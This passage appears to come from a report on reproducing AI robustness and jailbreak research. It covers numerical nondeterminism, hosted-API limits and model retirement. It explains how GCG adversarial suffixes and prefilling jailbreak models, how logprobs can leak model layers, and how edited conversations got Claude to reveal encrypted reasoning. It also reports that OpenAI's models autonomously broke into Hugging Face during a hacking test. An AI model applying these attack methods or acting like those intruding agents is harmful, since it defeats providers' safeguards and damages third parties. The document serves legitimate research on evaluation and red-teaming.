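Even if two teams use the right markers, they may send different system prompts without noticing. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of numerical errors, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system message stating its name, its maker and that it is a helpful assistant, but gave two DeepSeek models no system message. A team that copies only the question from a paper's appendix would leave out Qwen's message. That could matter a great deal in a jailbreaking test, because the attack has to overcome whatever instructions came before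 it.

### Sampling settings

Besides temperature, settings such as top-p affect how tokens are chosen. Top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of p. If a script omits these settings, the engine uses its own defaults or those in the model's files. Ollama's files for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had different sampling defaults from Patodiya's rebuilt copies, although the weights were identical.

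Limits on answer length can also change a score. The 4-bit version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini solved 11 of Patodiya's 15 short-test problems with a limit of 768 tokens per answer, and 9 with a limit of about 2,000. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at 4 bits solved all 15 under every setting Patodiya tried.

Many researchers fix the random seed so that the engine draws the same random numbers each time. This reproduces the output only if the model's probabilities are also the same. For example, if the token `for` covers the range up to 0.6001 on one machine, a draw of 0.6000 selects it. If that range ends at 0.5999 on another machine, the same draw selects a different token.

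### Why the order of addition matters

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws, the same weights and prompt often don't produce the same text every time, because computers round the results of their arithmetic.

The order in which a computer adds floating-point numbers can change the answer, because it rounds each sum to a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

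A language model adds up thousands of products in each layer. A graphics processor (GPU) computes these sums in parts, and how it splits them depends on the software and hardware. How much the split affects the result depends on the number format. BF16, a 16-bit format that many current models use, stores 7 bits of a number's significant digits. FP16, also a 16-bit format, stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23.

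Rounding errors usually leave the text unchanged because the most probable token is well ahead of the others, but they can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

In a program, one such change can alter everything after it. Suppose a model is writing a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, and `for` and `first` are nearly tied as the next token. If it picks `for`, it will probably loop over the characters. If it picks `first`, it will probably store the position of the first occurrence in a variable of that name. The model chooses each later token based on the text so far, so the two programs soon have little in common. One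 may then pass a unit test that the other fails, such as a test on a string that contains the character only once.

### Engines and number formats

Each inference engine has its own kernels, the routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the GPU, and different kernels may add numbers in different orders. Engines can also convert the same weights to different formats when they load them, depending on their defaults.

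Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured the effect of the format alone by running models with 1 to 7 billion weights in BF16 and FP16, with greedy decoding on identical hardware. The two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts. PyTorch's settings for deterministic computation made repeated runs identical within each format but did not remove the difference between formats.

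Most of the changed programs still got the same unit test result. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote identical text for only 26.2% of the HumanEval problems, but the test results matched for 97.6%. One version passed and the other failed on about 4 of the 164 problems. A team that repeats a renaming experiment in the other format can therefore expect a few test results to change, in both the original and the renamed problems, but not enough to erase a drop of 20%.

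Attacks that search for a weakness are probably more sensitive to tiny numerical differences. ALERT, for example, uses the classifier's confidence to guide its search for variable names, so a tiny difference can change which names it tries.

### Hardware and batch size

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes (the number of requests the engine processes together). On the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, a test of programming skill, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in BF16 had a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points across the configurations. The standard deviation was 1.67 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. In FP32, the figures were practically zero and 0.37 points.

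Reasoning models vary more because their outputs are longer and contain more near-ties where the text can diverge. On AIME'24, a mathematics test, the standard deviation for the DeepSeek model reached 9.15 points in BF16, although the test has only 30 problems, so each answer counts for over 3 points. Variation this large matters for some robustness studies. Most of the drops that Mahmud and colleagues found for coding agents were only a few points, so a change of hardware between the original and altered runs might hide a real drop or produce a false one.

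Results can also vary on a single server because kernels often split their sums differently when the batch size changes. The order of addition is fixed for a given batch, but on a shared server the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the variation to the timing of parallel threads, which they think changes the order of addition. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that this explanation is mostly wrong. Its test repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time.

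The lab then asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at his place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Patodiya's results support the lab's explanation. On a second machine with the same type of Nvidia GPU, the same build of Ollama and the same order of tasks, 15 files produced 225 answers that matched the first machine's byte for byte. On an Apple GPU, the five broken files that Patodiya reran gave different text from the Nvidia runs, though they still solved no tasks. A team can thus get exact repeats if it controls both the machine and the batches.

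Even identical programs can get different scores if the scoring machine is too busy. Patodiya's scorer at first failed every file on one problem, because that problem's slow tests sometimes hit the time limit while other tests ran in parallel. When Patodiya scored the same answers one at a time, 275 of the 305 files passed.

### What the fixes cost

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that the developers of the engine SGLang built on this work. Yuan and colleagues suggest computing in FP32, which leaves rounding errors but makes them too small to change most token choices. Their LayerCast method saves memory by storing the weights in BF16 and converting each one to FP32 only when the engine needs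 it. Du and colleagues use FP32 to recompute only the model's last step, which turns its internal state into a score for each token, and they do this only when the top two scores are almost equal.

| Fix | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | All 1,000 Feynman answers identical | 42 to 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26 |
| FP32 throughout | 2.2% of answers to a mathematics test differed between configurations, against over 90% in BF16 | About twice the memory and time |
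| LayerCast | Under 3.4% differed | 34% less memory than full FP32 |
| FP32 for near-ties only | BF16 and FP16 agreed exactly on 22 to 36 percentage points more prompts on one type of GPU | Under 4% more time |

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on another type of GPU or with another software version. The fix for near-ties stopped helping at batch sizes of 8 or more, because errors from earlier layers were too large at those sizes.

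A slowdown of 60% to 110% is tolerable for a test of 164 short problems, but less so for thousands of long agent runs. Where exact repeats are too slow, Yuan and colleagues recommend running the test several times with random sampling and reporting the average with error bars. If a team can do only one greedy run, they recommend FP32.

### When a company hosts the weights

Many open-weight models are too large for a university group to run. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official guide for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, gives 16 data-centre GPUs as the smallest set-up for long inputs. Researchers often use a hosting company's API instead. The company then chooses the quantisation, template, engine and hardware, and can change any of them without notice. Other customers' requests also affect the batch size. The researcher sees only the model's name and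 its answers.

Hosts also differ in ways unrelated to the weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found 23 hosts offering DeepSeek-V3 or R1 in a sample from late 2025. Across the models in the sample, prices varied less between hosts than speed, error handling or maximum input length did. A coding agent that fills its prompt with source files might work with one host and fail with another because of the length limit alone. Li and colleagues work for the company that runs the measuring service, and they did not check whether the hosts used the same weights.

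That is harder to check than it sounds. A researcher can't just compare two answers, because batch sizes alone can make them differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole samples of answers instead. They collected about ten answers per prompt from the published weights and ten from the host, and computed

distance = S(weights, weights) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(weights, host).

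S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, measured by the number of positions where their characters match. If the host runs the same model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble each other, and the distance between the two sets of answers is close to zero. The test flags a host if this distance is larger than chance would produce.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, and 11 failed. They counted a host as faithful if it matched either the full-precision or the 16-bit weights, so ordinary 16-bit conversion does not explain the failures. On HumanEval prompts, 5 of 15 failed, and the most expensive check cost 83 cents. All the versions from Together AI passed. Liang, one of Gao's colleagues on the study, co-founded that company, and the study states that nobody shared its results with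 the company before publication.

A failed test shows that the answers differ, but they may not be worse. The distance between hosts' answers was only moderately related to the difference in their HumanEval accuracy. A passed test also doesn't prove that the models are identical. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried a simple text classifier on the data that Gao and colleagues had released. The classifier recognised 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on the 8-billion-parameter model.

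The problem persisted in August 2026, when Wu and colleagues compared six third-party hosts of DeepSeek models with DeepSeek's own API. They sent each host 12 prompts about 50 times and compared how often each short answer appeared. All six differed significantly from DeepSeek's API, while a second sample from DeepSeek's API matched the first. With only 12 prompts, the test could not show whether a host had used other weights, stronger quantisation or only different software. It also used DeepSeek's API as the standard, so it did not check whether DeepSeek serves the weights it publishes.

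It is unclear how much such differences matter for code. Wu and colleagues found little connection between their measures and accuracy on a set of hard science questions. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks in a command line, the host with the most erratic output passed 82.6% of the tasks with the least exposure to the model and 13.6% of those with the most. But longer tasks are usually harder, and the gap between this host and the comparison host did not grow steadily with exposure.

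Some developers check hosts by testing what the hosted model can do. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, has a Vendor Verifier that sends about 4,000 requests and tests, among other things, whether the model calls tools correctly and can complete coding tasks. This would catch a broken template like the one in TheBloke's files, but a hosted model could pass and still respond differently to a jailbreak.

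Cryptographic methods could give a firmer answer. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks a small fraction of a provider's requests with verifiable computation, which lets an outsider confirm that a calculation was done correctly without repeating all of it. This reduced the provider's throughput by less than 1%, but it only works if the provider takes part. If the provider doesn't, a team that needs to know exactly which weights it is testing has to rent the GPUs and load the files itself.

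## What can a researcher not do through a proprietary API?

An API takes text and returns text, which is enough for some robustness tests. For example, a team can run the renaming test on HumanEval without access to the weights. Attacks that search for a weakness, studies of why a model fails, and exact repeats of earlier experiments usually need more than text input and output. Older hosted models offered some of the controls they depend on, but the newest ones do not.

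### Weights, gradients and activations

Anyone who has the weights can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. The best-known attack of this kind is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It searches for a suffix, usually gibberish, that gets a model to fulfil a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker chooses an opening for the reply, such as "Sure, here is the program", and computes

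L = −log p(opening | request + suffix),

so a lower L means that the model is more likely to begin its reply that way. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. If e_a and e_b are the vectors of tokens a and b, and g is the gradient of L at one position in the suffix, then replacing a with b at that position changes L by roughly

(e_b − e_a) · g.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 3 million ways to replace a single token in a 20-token adversarial suffix. With open weights, an attacker can compute the gradient at all 20 positions in one backward pass, use it to rank the replacements, and then run the model on only a few hundred of the best. Through an API, the attacker has to guess at replacements, or search on an open-weight model and hope that the suffix also works on the proprietary one.

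Without the weights, a researcher also can't see activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. Spiess and colleagues found that renaming variables cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 23.5 points, but only OpenAI can look for the cause in the model's activations. With an open-weight model, any team could run the original and renamed programs, copy activations one layer at a time from the first run into the second, and note where the right answer returns.

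Proprietary APIs also limit research on defences. A team can retrain an open-weight model on programs with renamed identifiers, or train a small classifier to recognise attacks from its activations. Some providers sell fine-tuning for some of their models, but they keep the resulting weights, so a second team can't download the hardened model and attack it.

### Token probabilities

ALERT, the renaming attack by Yang and colleagues, needs only the model's confidence in its answer. Suppose a hosted model gives the label "vulnerable" a probability of 90% before a variable is renamed and 88% afterwards. The label is the same, but the attacker knows that the new name helps. If the API returns no probabilities, the attacker has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Measuring a probability near 90% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes

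n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 3,457

answers for every name the attack tries, instead of one.

Some defences also need probabilities. A perplexity filter, for example, blocks prompts that contain very improbable text, as GCG's suffixes usually do. To test such a filter with a model's own probabilities, a researcher needs the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the API reference for one of its two main interfaces, a request can return probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but only for the reply, and not every model supports every setting. Claude's API returns none. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using OpenAI's software with Claude, lists the request for probabilities among the fields the service ignores.

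Google added token probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service, and its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* said the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". But J_Kvt later reported in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Another user, LossFunctionary, noticed in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that a newer Google interface had no setting for them, and a reply called this "working as intended". Even where the setting existed, Google sometimes limited its use. In an older thread, *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user reached the daily limit after three requests.

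### Sampling settings

Many published robustness tests, including ReCode, used greedy decoding to remove most of the randomness from their results. The newest proprietary models generally don't offer greedy decoding. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error for any temperature below 1. Google's Japanese-language guide to configuring Gemini, *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, lists temperature, top-p and several related settings as unsupported on the company's latest general-use models.

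OpenAI's rules on sampling settings depend on the model. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's forum, a user says that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p if its reasoning is switched off. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's current flagship, rejects requests to switch reasoning off. If the older rule still holds, researchers cannot control Astra's temperature.

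| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | Generally unavailable while a model reasons | Default values only on recent models | Unsupported on the latest general-use models |
| Token probabilities | Up to 20 per position, on some models | None | Missing from some newer models, according to users |
| Answers per request | Up to 128, on some models | 1 | 1 on the latest general-use models |
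| Random seed | Deprecated, and never guaranteed to work | Ignored | Not covered in the guide |

According to *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature ...*, a blog post about Google's migration guide, these two models accept old settings such as temperature but ignore them. A script written for greedy decoding would therefore run normally, and a second team might report a temperature of 0 that the model never used. This is riskier for reproduction than an error message, which would at least show the team that its set-up differs from the original.

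Fixed settings also affect pass@k. The best temperature can differ between pass@1 and pass@100, as it did for Codex, but a team can't search for it on a model that permits only one temperature. The team can still estimate both scores at that temperature, though with Claude it has to send a separate request for every sample.

### Hidden reasoning and edited conversations

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer may show why it failed. In a renaming test, for example, it might show whether the model confused two variables or made an arithmetic mistake. Researchers can read the full reasoning of an open-weight model. OpenAI provides only a summary, and may require an organisation to verify its identity before providing one for its latest models. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and can return a summary. A summary may leave out the step that went wrong.

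The hidden text can also spoil a test by using up the limit on answer length. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer when first using its models. If an older script sets the limit at, say, 1,000 tokens, the model might reach it before writing any code, and a scoring script that doesn't check for this would count the empty reply as a wrong answer.

Coding agents create another problem, because their reasoning carries over from one step to the next. Suppose a team publishes the complete record of a run in which an agent introduced a security flaw, and a second team wants to resume the run just before the mistake. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, only the account that produced the encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. If another account sends it, the API removes the reasoning and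 continues without an error. OpenAI also removes reasoning from another organisation. The second team would then be testing the model without its earlier reasoning.

Even the original team can't freely edit its saved runs. A natural robustness experiment would be to take a saved run, rename a variable in a file the agent has already read, and let the agent continue. Fable 5.2 returns an error if anything before a piece of reasoning has changed, unless the team agrees to discard that reasoning. GPT-6.2 models drop the reasoning after such an edit. The team can instead start a new run with the renamed file, but then it can't separate the effect of the name from other differences between the two runs.

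Fable 5.2 also rejects prefilling, in which the user writes the start of the model's reply. Prefilling is a simple jailbreak, because a model that seems to have begun a harmful answer often continues it. It is also the closest a chat model comes to ReCode's original test, in which a model directly continued a half-written function. With Fable 5.2, the researcher has to put the half-written function in a request and ask the model to finish it, which is a slightly different task.

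Researchers also cannot see the exact sequence of tokens that reaches a hosted model. They write their own system prompt, but the provider's software applies the chat template and may add or rearrange text. For example, Anthropic's compatibility service moves all system messages to the start of the conversation and joins them. An experiment on whether a system message works better early or late in the conversation would fail there, and the researchers would know why only if they had read the documentation. Finished products such as coding assistants usually add their own long system prompts, which their makers may not publish.

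### Filters and refusals

Fable 5.2 also runs with safety classifiers, separate programs that can stop a request. The customer can't switch them off, so a jailbreaking test measures the model and the classifiers together. That is useful for judging the product, but it doesn't show how the model would behave without the classifiers. The requests they block include attempts to extract the hidden reasoning, so a researcher who asks for it in the prompt may get a refusal.

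An optional setting retries most declined requests on another model, either Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. If a team turns this on and doesn't check which model answered, its attack success rate for Fable 5.2 will include replies from an older model.

Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, only to organisations that it has verified. In an earlier pair, Anthropic ran filtering classifiers on Fable 5 but not on Mythos 5. A verified organisation could compare the model with and without those filters, while a second team without approval could test only the filtered version.

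### What a search costs

Suppose a team runs an attack like ALERT on all 164 HumanEval problems, with 100 queries per problem. It can't remove chance by lowering the temperature, so it repeats the whole search five times. That makes 164 × 100 × 5 = 82,000 requests. If each request uses 500 tokens of input and 1,500 of output, including hidden reasoning, then at Fable 5.2's list price in December 2026 ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens) the experiment costs

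82,000 × (500 × $8 + 1,500 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $5,248.

For comparison, suppose a data-centre GPU rents for $3 an hour and an open-weight model produces 2,000 tokens a second when it handles many requests at once, though both figures vary a good deal. Generating the 123 million output tokens would take about 17 hours.

| Set-up | Price | Cost of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 input, $40 output per million tokens | $5,248 |
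| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 input, $20 output per million tokens | $2,624 |
| Open-weight model with 7 billion weights, one GPU | $3 an hour | $51 |
| Very large open-weight model, 16 GPUs | $48 an hour | $820 |

The cheapest option is also by far the weakest model, so the costs in the first and third rows aren't directly comparable. The last row is a fairer comparison, but its cost advantage depends on keeping the GPUs busy. If the team sent requests one at a time and the 16 GPUs produced only 100 tokens a second, the job would take 342 hours and cost about $16,400, three times as much as Fable 5.2. The team can avoid that here by attacking many problems in parallel.

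The API price is also harder to predict, because providers charge for reasoning tokens that the customer can't read. If each request used 25,000 output tokens, the bill for Fable 5.2 would rise to about $82,000.

Providers also limit how many requests and tokens an account can use per minute. Each query in a search depends on the answer to the previous one, so its queries must run in order. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 82,000 requests in a row would take 28 days. Running 50 searches at a time would cut this to about 14 hours, but only if the account's limits allow it. A well-funded laboratory can often negotiate higher limits, but a student who wants to check its result may not be able to.

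### Identity, location and terms of use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their APIs only in listed countries and regions, which do not include mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies anywhere that are majority-owned by groups based in unsupported regions. A laboratory in Beijing may therefore have no permitted way to repeat a Boston laboratory's attack on Claude, even though researchers in Boston can repeat its published attacks on open-weight models.

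Data rules can also exclude a team. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5.2 for 30 days unless it expressly authorises an exception. A company that has promised its clients not to let third parties store their source code can't test the model on that code, but it could use the code to test an open-weight model on its own computers.

Contracts also restrict which attacks researchers can run. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids jailbreaking its models to obtain harmful output without its permission, and OpenAI's terms forbid bypassing its safety measures. Both companies can suspend accounts, and OpenAI asks developers to attach an identifier to each of their users to help it find people who break its rules. To the provider, a team that resends a published list of jailbreaks to reproduce a study looks much like an attacker who found the list online. If the provider suspends the account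 halfway through, the team has results for only half of the prompts, and that half is probably not a random sample.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse the log with leading models behind commercial APIs. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker.

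The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and completed in hours a reconstruction that would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the attacker's data, including references to stolen credentials, never left the company. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, later said in a television interview, "we couldn't have done it with an API" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*).

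Hugging Face said its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its feedback to the providers. But it recommended that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. The company's business is hosting open models, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but its account of the refusals is specific and plausible.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking abilities. For the test, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such tasks, so Hugging Face had been working under stricter guardrails than the models that attacked it. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security users.

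The same kind of refusal can distort a robustness study. Suppose a team asks models to identify malicious programs, and a hosted model's guardrail blocks 30 of the 100 samples. If the team leaves these out, it compares the hosted model's score on 70 samples with an open-weight model's score on 100. If it counts them as errors, the hosted model's score reflects both its ability to recognise malware and the provider's policy. Either choice can be reasonable, but a team reproducing the study needs to know which one the first team made.

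### Why providers impose these limits

Providers use guardrails and identity checks to prevent misuse. A model that can help a program's owner find a flaw can also help an attacker find it, and the provider usually sees only the request, so it might give a known security company more freedom than an anonymous customer.

Many of the newer restrictions on reasoning are meant to stop distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Distillation can transfer abilities without the cost of developing them. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and some could get Claude to decrypt and print its encrypted reasoning by editing the conversation that came before it. Anthropic argues that a copied model may gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards. It also acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons to edit conversations,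 and offers them other ways to make some common changes.

Independent evidence shows that token probabilities can reveal part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using probabilities from the API and a setting that makes chosen tokens more likely. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. One layer is far from a complete model, but the result shows that the concern has some basis. The limits also protect the companies' income, since a copied model competes with the original.

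Tying reasoning to an account also protects privacy. Reasoning can contain private information that nobody notices because the transcript is encrypted, and Anthropic's check prevents a stranger who obtains the transcript from extracting that information. Rate limits stop a few customers from using up shared computing capacity.

It is less clear why Anthropic fixes the temperature. Anthropic notes that changing the temperature or top-p may leave text from some models without its watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as Claude's. It doesn't give this as the reason.

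### Who gets more access

The simplest schemes give researchers free credit. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000, and Anthropic has run a similar programme for work on AI safety. At Fable 5.2's price, $1,000 would pay for just under a fifth of the search described above. Credit makes an experiment cheaper but doesn't give researchers access to probabilities, reasoning or weights.

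Security teams can apply for vetted access through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. These programs suit companies and established research groups better than individuals, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations. A student who wants to repeat a verified group's experiment needs an institution willing to apply, and the provider can reject the application.

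Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They argued that the fear of lawsuits and suspended accounts discourages honest safety research, and that companies' own access programmes are no substitute because the companies choose who takes part. Under their proposal, developers would offer a legal safe harbour, promising not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules such as responsible disclosure of flaws. They would also offer a technical safe harbour, promising not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Independent bodies such as universities would help decide who qualifies for the technical safe harbour, or developers would at least provide a fair appeals process.

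A safe harbour would help reproduction mainly by covering the team reproducing a study as well as the original team. It would not give either team the weights, and it could be hard to operate. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, and if a provider has to wait for an outside body before suspending an account, real attacks may go on for longer.

Only a few evaluators get the deepest access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an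 agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

### Findings that outsiders can't repeat

An evaluator with privileged access inside the company may be able to read the full reasoning, switch off a filter or test a model before its release, and so obtain findings that no customer could. But a reader who doubts the result cannot run the same test. The evaluator's independence makes the finding more credible, and a detailed report lets others check the argument for mistakes, but neither is a reproduction in ACM's sense.

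The prototype involved in the Hugging Face intrusion is an extreme case. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it. In late July the company announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were assessing how the models had behaved. No outside team can check their conclusions about the prototype by running it, and there are good safety reasons for that restriction.

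Evaluators could partly solve this by repeating one another's work. OpenAI now has four embedded groups, and one could rerun another's test if its agreement covered the same model and question. That would catch many ordinary errors, though OpenAI would still decide which groups take part.

If the evaluator also runs the same test on an open-weight model and publishes the code, a second team can rerun that part of the study and may find a bug in the attack or the scoring that also affects the result for the proprietary model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends including an open model as a baseline.

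## What happens to a result when a proprietary model is changed or withdrawn?

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its family of code models, that it would shut the models down that Thursday. Codex had been free to use in a limited trial since 2021, and many researchers had built experiments on it. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an essay published that week by AI as Normal Technology, counted 96 computer science preprints with "Codex" in their abstracts. The number of affected studies was probably higher, since the count left out papers published elsewhere and papers still in progress.

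The shutdown affected at least one robustness study. *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) made small adversarial changes to questions and measured how often Codex still translated them into correct formal queries. The paper appeared at a conference in May, when most of the audience could no longer run the model. Research outside programming was affected too. jkronand (2023), who was writing a tutorial on prompting methods for school mathematics problems, complained on Twitter that all the field's papers from the past year or so had used one Codex model, code-davinci-002. That is surely an exaggeration, but the model was also popular for reasoning in plain English. ReCode, by contrast, tested CodeGen and other open-weight models, so anyone with the model files can still rerun its tests.

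OpenAI suggested that users move to GPT-3.5, which was worse than Codex in some settings. After complaints, it promised to keep Codex running for researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* quotes the explanation: "We didn't realize how much people liked this model." Researchers had to apply through the Researcher Access Program, and OpenAI decided whom to admit. It offered access for "a limited period of time" and didn't say how long.

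OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's history of retired models, lists code-davinci-002 twice, with shutdown dates of 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. The model was still running ten weeks after the first date, since OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure on 2 June. Approved researchers therefore probably had access until January 2024. That was long enough to finish a half-written paper, but it doesn't help a team that wants to check one now. *Deprecations* recommends two replacements. One of them, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had a shutdown date of 28 September 2026, and OpenAI will shut down the last snapshots of the other, GPT-4o, in January 2027.

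One reply to jkronand on Twitter pointed out that companies can support a product only for so long. Another accepted the concern about archiving, but warned against investing too much in the behaviour of particular models while the best ones keep changing. That warning is fair for studies of how well current models write code, but weaker for a study that compares two defences, because a later team can add a third defence to the comparison only by testing it on the same model.

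### What can change behind a model's name

A snapshot is one dated version of a proprietary model, such as `gpt-4-0613`. An alias, such as `gpt-4`, is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. A script that called `gpt-4` in April 2023 reached `gpt-4-0314`, and by that autumn the same script reached `gpt-4-0613`. It isn't always clear from a name whether it is an alias or refers to a fixed snapshot. For example, `claude-opus-4-5` has no date, but Anthropic treats it as a second name for the snapshot `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`.

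| What the provider does | What happens when a second team reruns the old script | How the team can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Points an alias at a newer snapshot | It tests a different model under the same name | From the provider's announcements, or from the snapshot name that some APIs return with each answer |
| Changes the service around a snapshot | It probably tests the same weights, but with different filters, software or settings | Often only if the provider announces the change |
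| Retires a snapshot | It gets an error | From the error |

Many papers don't give enough detail for a second team to tell whether the model has since been changed or withdrawn. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 and found that 53 did not identify their models precisely and that none of those 53 discussed the problem.

A new snapshot can also break the scoring code. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 the same 50 easy programming problems. The share of answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code, which a Python interpreter rejects. Removing the marks before running the programs would have led to a very different conclusion.

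Changes to the service are harder to notice. In August and early September 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. One fault occasionally made the models choose tokens that should have been very unlikely, which could put obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic explained the faults in September, but a team that measured pass@1 in August would have seen the same model name as in July.

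Even an announced change can break an old script. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects temperature, top-p and top-k for every Claude model, whereas earlier versions restrict them only on recent models. A greedy-decoding test of Claude Haiku 4.5 should therefore still run if the script specifies an older API version, but will fail if it specifies the new one.

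### Ten snapshots of OpenAI's models

Evertz and colleagues also ran their secret-key test on every snapshot of four OpenAI models then available. In this test, attackers try to make a model reveal a key from its system prompt. They planned 1,000 attempts per snapshot, spread over the same 16 types of attack. The table adds the date when access to each snapshot ended or will end.

| Snapshot | Attack success rate | End of access |
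|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 4.63% | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 16.11% | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-0314 | 9.56% | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 8.05% | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 1.81% | 26 March or 23 October 2026 (OpenAI lists both) |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 2.13% | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 2.31% | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 1.01% | 23 October 2026 |
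| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 0.10% | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 0.20% | 14 January 2027 |

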